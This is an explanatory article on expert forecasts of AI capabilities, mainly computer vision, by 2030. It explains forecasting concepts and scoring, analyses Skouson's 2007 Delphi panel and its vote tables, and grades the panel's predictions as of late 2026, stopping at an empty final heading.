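# Expert forecasts of computer vision and other AI capabilities by 2030

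## What an expert forecast of an AI capability contains

An expert forecast of an AI capability is a judgement, by someone with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record, about when computers will be able to do a specific task, such as driving a car in city traffic or picking out a face in a crowd. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI alone, the oldest from 1972, and cited a 2018 count of around 1,300 public predictions about it. Since 2007, researchers, institutes and governments have often chosen 2030 as the end date for their forecasts. That date is now only a few years off, so a fair part of what the experts expected has already happened or failed to happen.

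Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information about what images and video show. People do most of this effortlessly, so its difficulty is easy to underestimate. In 1966 some researchers thought an undergraduate summer project would be enough to attach a camera to a computer and have the computer describe the scene, but work on the problem has now continued for sixty years.

Five vision tasks recur in the forecasts. Image classification assigns a whole picture to a category, such as "dog" or "fire engine". Object detection also locates each object within the picture, usually by drawing a box around it. Action recognition identifies what someone in a video is doing, such as opening a door or falling over. 3D reconstruction recovers the shape and position of real objects from one or more flat images. Face recognition matches a face to a particular person, either to confirm a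 claimed identity, as at a passport gate, or to find that person in a database. Progress on one task may not carry over to the others, so a forecast that "computers will see as well as people by 2030" is too vague to check.

### Milestone, criterion, date and probability

A forecast that someone can check has four parts: a milestone, a resolution criterion, a date and a probability. The milestone is the capability whose arrival is being forecast. For example, an expert might predict that computers will detect patients' falls on hospital video as reliably as a nurse who watches the same screens. This leaves open which hospitals, what hours and how many false alarms are allowed. The resolution criterion is the evidence, specified beforehand, that would show the milestone has arrived. For the fall detector, it might be a published test on 1,000 hours of unfamiliar video from twenty hospitals,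 in which the system misses no more falls than the median nurse and raises no more false alarms. The expert might give a 50% probability that a system will meet this criterion by the end of 2033.

Precise criteria have a drawback, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND. The review defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Public forecasting platforms need a version of AGI that somebody can verify, which makes the target narrower and easier to reach. Their dates are therefore probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions, though both could be correct because they refer to different targets.

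Some forecasts are also conditional. In a survey from the early 2010s, which appeared online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". If a war halts research, such a forecast no longer applies, so it can't be counted as wrong.

### Three dates for one capability

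In 2027, a laboratory might have a fall detector that works on clean video from its own test ward. The detector might not match a nurse on unfamiliar wards until 2033, and most hospitals might not have it running until 2045, after they have bought cameras, satisfied regulators and debated privacy. These dates are also invented, but all three could be correct. If three experts each gave a different one as "the date when computers can detect falls", their forecasts would span eighteen years, even though the experts might agree on all three dates.

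Survey designers know this and try to specify the stage. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a series of surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Respondents estimated when individual tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task in less than a year if it chose to. That is close to "possible in a laboratory", and it doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses to build the system.

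"As good as a person" is harder to define, because the person used for comparison varies between surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the AI Impacts surveys, machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent could reasonably give these three milestones dates that are decades apart.

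The lag between a working system and widespread use also varies. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. They also cite ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Software that runs on equipment people already own can spread very fast. The lag for a fall detector that needs new cameras and a hospital's approval is probably closer to that of the factories.

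Even specialists can confuse capability with deployment. The RAND review separates the two with some care, but it describes one milestone from the AI Impacts surveys, the full automation of labour, as requiring economic deployment. The questionnaire's instructions were "Think feasibility, not adoption." (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Grace and colleagues think some of their own respondents may have misread the question in the same way. If so, part of the apparent pessimism about the technology reflects how quickly respondents expect employers to adopt it.

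### Median, interval and the chance by 2030

Suppose the expert on fall detection now gives three dates instead of one: a 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2060. The middle date is her median forecast, which she thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. Newspapers would report it as "expert predicts 2033", and a reader would conclude that she does not expect the milestone by 2030.

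Her other two answers allow a better reading. Between 2027 and 2033 her probability climbs by 40 percentage points in six years. If it climbs in a straight line, half of that rise has taken place by 2030:

10% + (3 ÷ 6) × 40% = 30%.

So she gives about a 30% chance by 2030, which can't be worked out from her median of 2033 alone. A colleague might give 10% by 2031, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2036. He has the same median, but his chance by 2030 is below 10%. The straight line is a simplification. Survey analysts usually fit a smooth curve to the three points, which would change the 30% somewhat.

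The range from 2027 to 2060 is her 80% interval, since she leaves 10% on either side. A 90% interval, which a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, would run from her 5% date to her 95% date and be wider. Her 80% interval is lopsided, with six years before the median and 27 after it. The last 10% covers every date after 2060 and the possibility that the capability is never achieved. Müller and Bostrom's survey form had a separate box for that possibility, marked "never".

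A forecast like this also changes as time passes, even if the forecaster learns only that the milestone has not arrived. Suppose 2030 ends without a fall detector. The expert must drop the 30% she had placed on the years up to then and rescale the remaining 70% to total 100%. Her chance by 2033 falls from 50% to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. Her median moves ten years later, from 2033 to roughly 2043 (again assuming straight lines between her points), although she has not changed her mind about the technology. A predicted date that keeps moving later can be a sign of bad forecasting, but is not proof on its own.

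### Unsure experts and divided experts

When several experts make forecasts, they can also differ from one another, and an average hides this. If ten experts each put 50% on the fall detector by 2030, the average is 50%. It is also 50% if five say 95% and five say 5%. The experts in the first panel are unsure, while those in the second are confident and half of them are badly mistaken. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that found a somewhat similar split over whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% likelihood and another quarter only 30%.

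The answers that Müller and Bostrom collected show both kinds of spread at once. Each respondent named three years for the arrival of human-level machines as they defined them:

| Probability of arrival | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years |

A group's median is its middle answer. The medians run from 2022 to 2075, which gives a rough idea of how unsure a typical respondent was. The standard deviations measure disagreement among respondents, which was very large at the 50% level. The mean there is 41 years later than the median, evidently because some people named very distant years (the form went up to 5000). The median is therefore usually safer to quote than the mean, though it doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed.

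Published charts add another source of confusion, sampling error, which arises because only some researchers were surveyed. A larger sample reduces this error but doesn't change how much researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around their 2023 curve is narrower than the one for 2022 only because more people responded, not because opinions had converged. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, uses bars around individual milestones to show how uncertain the respondents were, not how precisely the survey had measured their average view.

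### Calibration and scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives a 30% chance to each of twenty unrelated milestones, about six should be reached by their deadlines. Of a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the true value. A single outcome is weak evidence of how well calibrated an expert is. If the fall detector is built in 2029, that alone does not make a forecast of 30% by 2030 a mistake.

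The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It subtracts 1 from the probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. A 30% forecast therefore scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 perfect and 1 the worst possible. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Some papers, including Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) in *Forecasting*, write the score with a minus sign, so that higher is better.

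Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose an expert believes an event has a 30% chance of happening and reports a probability *q*. Her expected penalty is 0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*², which is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 0.3. If the penalty were the gap itself, her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4*q*, and she would do best to report zero, as if the event were impossible. Petropoulos and colleagues call a scoring rule "proper" if the truthful answer has the best expected score, and they note that improper rules remain in common use.

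Good calibration alone does not make a forecast very useful. If 40 of 100 milestones arrive on time, a forecaster who gave each a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but has not told anybody which ones to expect. Her Brier score, for which lower is better, is 0.24. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to fifty milestones, including the 40 that arrived, and 0% to the rest is equally well calibrated but scores 0.08.

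Deadlines can make scores unfair. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event forecast for 7 July that happens on 14 July. Anyone who gave it a high probability scores badly, even though most people would call the forecast good. A full curve, with a probability for every date, reduces this problem.

Forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, because under most definitions there is no agreement that it has arrived. A good record on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI either. Narrower milestones whose dates have passed, which many of the vision forecasts offer, are therefore a better test of whether experts can forecast AI capabilities at all.

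### Benchmarks, time horizons and superforecasters

Many resolution criteria use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which AI systems receive a score. A well-known vision benchmark is the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 object categories. Benchmarks are easy to apply and fairly unambiguous, but a system can score well without having the capability the test is meant to measure. Test questions leak into training data, and developers tune their systems to the test. Benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, an examination in 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90%. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, after which the leading systems' scores were so close that the test could hardly distinguish between them. A forecaster could have predicted those scores correctly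 and still have been wrong about what the systems could do at work.

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% version in 2025. A system with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The five hours refers to the person's time, not the system's running time. The horizon would be shorter at a higher success rate. METR built the measure on software tasks, so it is weak evidence about vision.

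Who should do the forecasting is an open question. AI researchers know the technology but may lack forecasting skill, as Grace and colleagues concede. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, usually from earlier tournaments, but they often have no special knowledge of AI. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's forecasts of AGI.

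### Where the forecasts come from

The forecasts come from five kinds of source. In surveys, many experts answer the same questions. Some surveys are run once, while those using the Delphi method have several anonymous rounds, in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In contests, entrants answer precisely worded questions with closing dates and are scored once the outcomes are known. Trend lines extend a measured series, such as benchmark scores, into the future, so their accuracy depends on the series continuing as before. Scenarios describe possible futures, often in some detail, and may not include probabilities. Predictions published by individual inventors, company leaders and small research groups are the hardest to score, because the forecasters choose their own wording and often leave out the resolution criterion, the probability or both.

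## The 2007 Delphi panel on computer vision by 2030

In 2007, senior computer vision researchers told the US Air Force what they expected their field to achieve by 2030. Mark Skouson's *How the Air Force Should Stay Engaged in Computer Vision Technology Development* (2007) describes how he questioned them and includes each panellist's votes, so readers can check his conclusions against the data.

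Skouson was an Air Force major writing for the Air War College. A 1996 Air Force study had described future pilotless aircraft and intelligence systems that would find targets in images by themselves. Image processing and artificial intelligence were in the top 11 of its 43 key technologies. By 2007 the Department of Defense depended on companies and universities for much of this technology, so Skouson asked researchers there when it would be ready.

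### Eleven experts and 35 advances

Skouson looked for people with at least ten years of research experience in computer vision. He contacted about 35, and 15 agreed to take part. Thirteen returned the first questionnaire and 11 completed the second round. All 13 had doctorates in computer science, electrical engineering or a related field, and had held them for about 26 years on average. All but two were fellows of at least one technical society. Four worked in industrial research and nine at universities. The two who did not complete the second round were both fellows from universities.

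The panel was small on purpose. Skouson followed the selection procedure in Okoli and Pawlowski's *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool* (2004), which recommends 10 to 18 experts and describes the panel as a virtual meeting rather than a sample of a profession. The panel's eleven votes are therefore weak evidence of what vision researchers in general believed in 2007.

The first questionnaire had three open questions. Panellists named up to five significant advances they expected in computer vision or image pattern analysis by 2030, up to five technical hurdles, and any non-technical factors that might hold the field back. Skouson tried to keep each round under 30 minutes because the panellists were busy.

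He merged duplicate answers to the first question into a list of 35 advances. The open question kept him from steering the panel, but it also biased the list, which included only advances that at least one panellist had predicted for 2030 or earlier. A sceptic's list might have included more advances that the panel thought out of reach, so optimism about these 35 doesn't carry over to computer vision in general.

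Some items were hard to date because of their wording. One was "progress toward" human-like recognition of military targets. Another was that face detection would improve slowly and be effective in complex scenes by 2030, which already contains a date. Merging the experts' predictions also removed some of them. One expert predicted that a system shown one or more pictures of an object would recognise it in new pictures with different lighting and angles, but the final list has no separate item for this.

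In the second round, each panellist predicted when each advance would be "mature": by 2014, from 2015 to 2022, from 2023 to 2030, or after 2030. Two panellists also answered "impossible" for some advances. Skouson defined "mature" as in widespread use or as good as human performance. Either is enough, and the two can happen many years apart. Only widespread use applies to some items, such as a gigapixel video sensor, because there is no human performance to match. Some panellists expected legal liability or slow public acceptance to delay self-driving cars. But a car that drives as well as a person would already meet the definition, so these panellists were probably thinking only of widespread use.

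When an answer covered two periods, Skouson gave each half a vote, and his table has thirds where an answer covered three. He then ran a third round, in which nobody changed an answer.

### The Delphi method and its record

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s for problems on which nobody has complete information. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features: anonymity, repeated rounds with feedback, and a statistical summary of the last round as the group's opinion. Anonymity should stop a talkative or eminent panellist from swaying the others, and it lets people change their minds without losing face.

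*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes the classic Delphi procedure. The first round is open, as Skouson's was, and the organiser turns the answers into a questionnaire. Panellists then give numbers, often the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have occurred. The organiser sends back the group's median and its quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers. Panellists whose answers fall outside the quartiles may have to explain why. The rounds continue until the answers settle, usually after two or three.

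Dalkey begins his case for asking a group by comparing its median answer with the individual ones. If 11 experts each name a year and the true year is later than their median, the expert with the median answer and the five with earlier answers are all at least as far from the truth as the median is. If the true year is earlier, the same is true of the median expert and the five with later answers. The median is therefore always at least as accurate as six of the 11 experts. Dalkey calls this a very weak statement, and the whole panel can still be wrong. He also points out that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

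In 1968, RAND tested whether feedback helps by asking 14 groups of students some 350 general-knowledge questions, which drew about 13,000 answers. Face-to-face discussion more often made the groups' estimates worse than better, while anonymous feedback more often improved them. The average first-round error also rose with the spread of the answers, which is a reason to put less trust in the items that divided Skouson's panel.

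Skouson relied on a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), for evidence of the method's accuracy. Delphi panels were more accurate than "statistical groups", whose members answer without interacting, in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary group meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. The evidence is weaker than these tallies suggest. In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright class only five of the 12 favourable results as significant improvements over rounds, and the other seven as qualified support. Most participants were students, often answering almanac questions. In one study, forecasts of when an event would happen became more accurate over the rounds, but forecasts of whether it would happen did not.

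Sackman, who was at RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), and wanted to replace it with rigorous questionnaire methods. There is especially little evidence to support distant forecasts like the 2007 panel's, which looked 23 years ahead. Okoli and Pawlowski believe that follow-up studies have demonstrated the method's long-range accuracy, but *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other safety-critical industries, found what seemed to be only one study of the question.

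A more basic problem with applying this record to Skouson's panel is that none of his experts changed their answers between rounds. In RAND's experiments, opinions usually converged markedly from round to round, according to *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968). Skouson notes that consensus on forecasts can be hard to reach, and Rowe and Wright accept stable disagreement as a good reason to stop. But a Delphi panel can only become more accurate between rounds if someone revises an answer. Skouson's final votes are identical to those from before the feedback, so his panel was in effect a statistical group, the kind that Delphi panels usually outperform.

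The feedback may have been partly responsible. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright, accuracy improved most when panellists saw one another's reasons instead of averages. Skouson invited reasons in the first round, but he doesn't describe what the panel saw before the third. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that adding rounds prolongs the exercise and can lead more people to drop out.

### What the panel predicted

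Skouson sorted the 35 advances by how many panellists dated them after 2030. He called 17 of them "easiest", because everyone who answered expected them by 2030. The seven with one dissenter were "moderately difficult", and the 11 with two or more were "most difficult". Across all 35 advances, about 37% of the votes were for 2014 or earlier, 69% for 2022 or earlier and 89% for 2030 or earlier.

These are the votes on 12 of the advances:

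| Advance | By 2014 | 2015–2022 | 2023–2030 | After 2030 or impossible | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial inspection | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biometrics in place of passwords and keys | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D structure from moving images | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelling large image databases by meaning | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras that identify people in public places | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
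| Self-driving on long stretches of freeway | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recognising categories of object in cluttered scenes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Self-driving in mixed traffic | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Face detection in complex, fixed scenes | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Recognising the faces of uncooperative people | 0 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual understanding for humanoid robots | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 |
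| "Visual thinking systems" | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 0 |

Industrial inspection was the only unanimous item. "Visual thinking systems", which would be capable of artistic abstraction, association and visual creativity, came last. The one person who expected them by 2014 argued that vision systems had already created art in some cases.

The panel's forecasts differed widely between similar tasks. All 11 panellists expected biometrics, including face recognition of people who cooperate with the camera, to replace passwords and keys by 2022. Only five expected computers to recognise uncooperative people by then. Seven panellists expected self-driving on freeways by 2022, but three expected it in mixed traffic by then. Six put both kinds of self-driving in the same period, and the other five put mixed traffic one period later.

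### Driving in mixed traffic, vote by vote

The votes on driving in mixed traffic were 1, 2, 5 and 3. Adding them up in order gives the share of the panel that expected the milestone by the end of each period:

- by 2014: 1 ÷ 11 = 9%
- by 2022: (1 + 2) ÷ 11 = 27%
- by 2030: (1 + 2 + 5) ÷ 11 = 73%

The group's median forecast, the sixth of the 11 answers, falls between 2023 and 2030. The votes don't allow a more precise estimate.

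The 73% is the share of panellists who voted for self-driving by 2030 or earlier, not the probability that it would happen. None of them gave a probability. Suppose each panellist picked the side of 2030 that seemed more likely. Then the eight who voted for 2030 or earlier thought the chance was at least 50%, and the other three thought it was at most 50%. If the eight were barely above 50% and the three thought it almost impossible, the panel's average chance was about 8 × 50% ÷ 11 = 36%. If the eight were certain and the three were close to undecided, it was about (8 × 100% + 3 × 50%) ÷ 11 = 86%. The votes are consistent with any average in that range.

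Panellists may also have read the question in different ways. It asked when an advance would be mature, so some may have chosen the period containing their median date and others the period they thought most likely. These can differ. For example, an expert might give a 20% chance to the years up to 2014, 20% to 2015–2022, 25% to 2023–2030 and 35% to everything later. Her median date falls in 2023–2030, since she gives a 65% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, but her most likely period is "after 2030".

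With so few people voting, one changed vote would move the share by nine percentage points. If the two experts who dropped out had voted, the share could have been between 62% and 77%.

### How the experts hedged

Nobody asked the panellists how sure they were, but several expressed doubt in other ways, such as by attaching a condition. The prediction about cameras that identify people in public places begins "If Moore's Law holds up", referring to the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. Ten of the 11 panellists gave this prediction a date of 2030 or earlier, but some may have doubted that Moore's law would hold. Someone who gave the cameras a 90% chance if it held, and gave it a 70% chance of holding, might have put the overall chance as low as 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.

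Some items also covered only a restricted version of the task. The item on recognising categories of object covers only visible objects, a limited number of categories and simple arrangements. Even so, two of the ten respondents expected it after 2030. The face detection item is limited to fixed scenes, and the item on automated mapping is mainly about updating existing maps.

Panellists could also spread an answer over several periods, and did so in 21 of 373 answers. Nearly half of these came from one person, expert 2 in Skouson's table, whose answer on visual aids for blind people, for example, ran from 2015 to beyond 2030. A split answer is the closest thing in the study to an interval, but panellists didn't always split an answer because they were unsure about timing. On one camera-network item, a panellist's date depended on how sophisticated the system had to be, so the uncertainty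 was about what the milestone meant.

The panellists agreed little about the technical obstacles. Two wanted faster computers, two wanted systems to combine different kinds of sensor, and a few mentioned better models of objects. One panellist saw no fundamental breakthrough in the previous decade and expected none in the next two, only cumulative progress over years of hard work. That view is compatible with the panel's optimistic dates if most of the 35 advances needed no breakthrough.

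The most common non-technical worry was funding, which panellists thought could be cut for reasons such as war, recession or environmental damage. They also worried about social acceptance. One panellist thought that society would not tolerate the mistakes of automatic systems even if they made fewer than people do, and another foresaw trouble if biometrics worked better for one race or sex than for another. A third blamed earlier disappointments on researchers who had promised their sponsors too much.

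These worries can't be used to correct the votes, because nobody estimated how likely they were or how much delay they would cause. The dates may also already allow for them. Müller and Bostrom later told their respondents to assume that no major disruption would occur, but Skouson's panel had no such instruction, so a panelist who voted for 2023–2030 could have assumed that funding would continue or could have allowed for the risk of cuts.

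### Differences between panellists

The group totals conceal very different sets of answers. Skouson kept the names secret but numbered the experts, and four of them show the range:

| Panellist | By 2014 | 2015–2022 | 2023–2030 | After 2030 or impossible | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 9 | 20 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert 3 | 4 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert 4 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
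| Expert 5 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Experts 9 and 4 gave very different forecasts. Expert 9 put no items after 2030, not even humanoid vision or visual thinking, while Expert 4 put seven there, including self-driving in mixed traffic and recognizing object categories.

The experts can't simply be ranked from optimist to pessimist, however. Expert 3 expected very little by 2014 but nearly everything by 2030. Expert 5 cast the most votes both for the earliest period and for after 2030 or "impossible", with almost none in between. This person expected visual thinking systems by 2014 but considered the face detection item impossible. Expert 5 may have seen most problems as either nearly solved or fundamentally hard, or may have interpreted some items unusually.

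Expert 11 put only the two self-driving items after 2030, and expected face detection by 2014 and visual thinking by 2030. Worry about liability or public acceptance would explain this pattern better than a low opinion of the technology, but the comments are anonymous, so nobody can match them to the votes.

### Where the study and its votes disagree

Skouson calls the panel "quite optimistic" because, for 34 of the 35 advances, a majority expected arrival by 2030. His table shows a majority for only 33. The exceptions are visual thinking and visual understanding for humanoid robots, and the vote on the second was tied five to five. The discrepancy has little effect on the overall picture, but humanoid vision is among the most demanding items on the list.

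The description of self-driving contains a more serious error. Skouson calls intelligent transportation "moderately difficult", a label he reserves for advances with one dissenter. But two panelists put freeway driving after 2030 and three put driving in mixed traffic after 2030, so both items meet his rule for "most difficult". An Air Force planner who read only the text would have thought the panel was more confident about autonomous vehicles than it was.

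The rule for classifying advances as "easiest" or "most difficult" can mislead because it depends only on votes after 2030. Labelling image databases by meaning is among the "easiest" because nobody put it after 2030, but only five of the 11 people who voted expected it by 2022, and the other six chose 2023–2030. Freeway driving is among the "most difficult", although seven people expected it by 2022. The group's median forecast is earlier for freeway driving than for image labelling.

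Two of Skouson's recommendations, that the Air Force invest in sensor networks and in ways to combine their data, rest partly on another doubtful comparison. He concluded that automatic target recognition might mature by 2022 with several sensors, but perhaps not until 2030 without them. Seven of 11 votes on the item that mentions several sensors were for dates by 2022, compared with four of ten on the other item. But the item with several sensors is about "progress toward" recognising targets, while the other is about categories of object in natural scenes, so it's unclear from the votes how much of the difference was due to the sensors.

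Some panellists also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Four dated the recognition of uncooperative faces after 2030 or thought it might be impossible. Yet three of these four expected cameras that identify people in public places by 2030, two of them by 2014. People in a street rarely pose for a camera, so these answers are consistent only if the cameras could identify people by something other than their faces, such as the way they walk. Rowe and Wright advise organisers who collect probabilities to look for inconsistencies and point them out to the forecasters. The third round would have been a good time to do the same with these dates.

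## How the 2007 panel's predictions have turned out

By late 2026, the panel's periods ending in 2014 and 2022 had ended, and half of the period from 2023 to 2030 had passed. The grades below are editorial judgements, not Skouson's or the panel's. An advance counts as reached if it is "mature" in late 2026, meaning that it is either widely used or performs at human level. The table grades each advance on both criteria, with a dash where no human standard applies. "Doubtful" means that the evidence is thin or that the answer depends on how one reads the wording.

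Independent tests support the grades for face recognition, and practitioners' accounts support those for factory vision. Most of the other grades are provisional because they rely on well-known product histories, without a measured comparison.

The table lists the advances in the order the panel expected them, based on the share of votes for 2022 or earlier.

| Advance | Votes for 2022 or earlier | Widespread use | Human level | Grade |
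|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial inspection | 100% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Motion capture without a controller | 100% | Yes | – | Reached |
| Biometrics in place of passwords and keys | 100% | Yes | Yes | Reached |
| Automatic camera calibration | 100% | Doubtful | – | Doubtful |
| Miniature sensors with on-board computing | 97% | Yes | – | Reached |
| Computer-aided detection in medical scans | 97% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
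| Automatic map updating | 95% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Gigapixel video sensors | 91% | No | – | Not reached |
| Stereoscopic television and internet films | 91% | No | – | Not reached |
| Viewer-controlled zoom and pan in video | 90% | Doubtful | – | Doubtful |
| Computer analysis of pathology samples | 87% | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Computers in almost all everyday objects | 82% | Doubtful | – | Doubtful |
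| Easy 3D capture of moving scenes | 82% | Doubtful | – | Doubtful |
| 3D structure from moving images | 82% | Yes | – | Reached |
| Smart cameras that work together | 79% | Doubtful | – | Doubtful |
| Intelligent surveillance | 76% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Reading handwriting in various alphabets | 74% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Finding networked photos and videos | 73% | Yes | – | Reached |
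| Natural interface using vision and speech | 73% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Glasses-free 3D displays | 70% | No | – | Not reached |
| Visual aids for blind people | 67% | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| Real-time 3D from camera networks | 64% | Doubtful | – | Doubtful |
| Progress toward target recognition | 64% | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Self-driving on long stretches of freeway | 64% | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
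| Cameras that output interpretations | 60% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Face detection in complex, fixed scenes | 55% | Yes | Yes | Reached |
| Labelling large image databases by meaning | 45% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Cameras that identify people in public places | 45% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Recognising the faces of uncooperative people | 45% | Yes | Doubtful | Reached |
| Self-configuring vision systems | 44% | No | – | Not reached |
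| Recognising categories of object | 40% | Yes | Yes | Reached |
| Self-driving in mixed traffic | 27% | No | Yes | Reached |
| Artificial eyes that work | 27% | No | No | Not reached |
| Visual understanding for humanoid robots | 25% | No | No | Not reached |
| "Visual thinking systems" | 14% | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

In total, 18 were reached, 11 are doubtful and six were not reached. The definition requires either widespread use or human-level performance. If it required both, only seven of the 18 would still pass, and four of those seven have no human standard to meet.

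Several predictions are hard to grade because of how the panel worded them. Nearly every new appliance contains a computer, but chairs and cups do not, so the prediction about "almost all everyday objects" is true or false depending on which objects count. Anyone can pan around a 360-degree video online, though few people do. Engineers still use printed targets to calibrate cameras for precise measurement, so it is hard to call camera calibration "solved".

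### Factories, phones and 3D screens

Industrial inspection, the only item on which the panel was unanimous, is easy to judge. Vision Systems Design's *Machine Vision Insights from Industry Experts on Three Decades of Progress* (2026) collects the views of seven members of the trade magazine's advisory board. One of them, David Dechow, calls automated inspection "almost a requirement in manufacturing". The members' accounts are less clear on whether it performs at a human level. Rule-based systems do well on clearly defined tasks, but defects that vary in shape or texture have needed AI.

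Comments from the same engineers help assess two predictions that are harder to judge. William Schramm says that vision systems "will" be able to improve themselves through on-the-job training. If people who build these systems still expect self-configuration in the future, it has probably not matured. Rex Lee expects greater use of swarms of imagers, but cameras already work together in some places, such as sports stadiums, so the prediction about cooperating cameras is only doubtful.

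Controller-free motion capture arrived early. In November 2010, Microsoft released Kinect, a depth camera for its Xbox console. Kinect measured the distance to each point in the room, and its software estimated the positions of the player's joints. Microsoft stopped making Kinect after selling more than 20 million, but headsets and phones now track hands and bodies with built-in cameras.

Nine of the 11 panellists expected biometrics to replace passwords and keys by 2014, which was somewhat too early. Apple added a fingerprint reader to the iPhone in 2013 and face recognition in 2017, and other manufacturers added similar features. People can now unlock most new smartphones, and often their bank accounts, with a fingerprint or face. Passwords remain as a fallback, so the replacement is incomplete. Accuracy is no longer a serious obstacle. In the fingerprint test that the US National Institute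 of Standards and Technology (NIST) relaunched after 13 years, the biometrics company Idemia failed to find the correct match in 0.03% of searches against 1.6 million images, while at most 0.1% of searches for people outside the database produced a false match. The company says accuracy has improved five to ten times since 2012, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*.

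The 3D screens failed instead because most viewers didn't want them enough to keep buying them. Manufacturers promoted stereoscopic television heavily from 2010, but the last large ones had stopped making it by 2017. Nintendo's 3DS, a handheld console with a glasses-free 3D screen, sold more than 70 million units before the company discontinued it in 2020. Both items might pass under a rule that counted any past success, but neither is in widespread use now. All 11 panellists expected gigapixel video cameras by 2030, and seven expected them by 2014. Engineers have built such cameras for aerial surveillance by combining many smaller sensors, but ordinary buyers have no use for them.

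### Labels and object categories

The panel was too cautious about recognising ordinary things in pictures. Six of 11 panellists expected automatic labelling of large image databases to arrive in 2023–2030, but by the mid-2010s people could search their unlabelled photo collections for "dog" or "beach". Skouson assumed that commercial systems would take labels from surrounding text, and warned that Air Force reconnaissance images have no such text. His objection no longer holds because modern systems work from the pixels. However, software trained on holiday photographs may still do badly on aerial ones.

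Object category recognition meets both parts of the definition, but only because the item covers a restricted version of the task. In 2015, software exceeded an estimate of human accuracy on the ImageNet test. The unrestricted task, which includes objects that are rare, partly hidden or seen from odd angles, is much harder to grade.

The panel was most clearly too pessimistic about face detection. Three panellists expected it after 2030 or considered it impossible, even for fixed scenes. Cameras that detected faces to focus on them were already on sale when the panel voted, and within a few years phones and social networks routinely detected faces too.

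### Cars, eyes, robots and pictures

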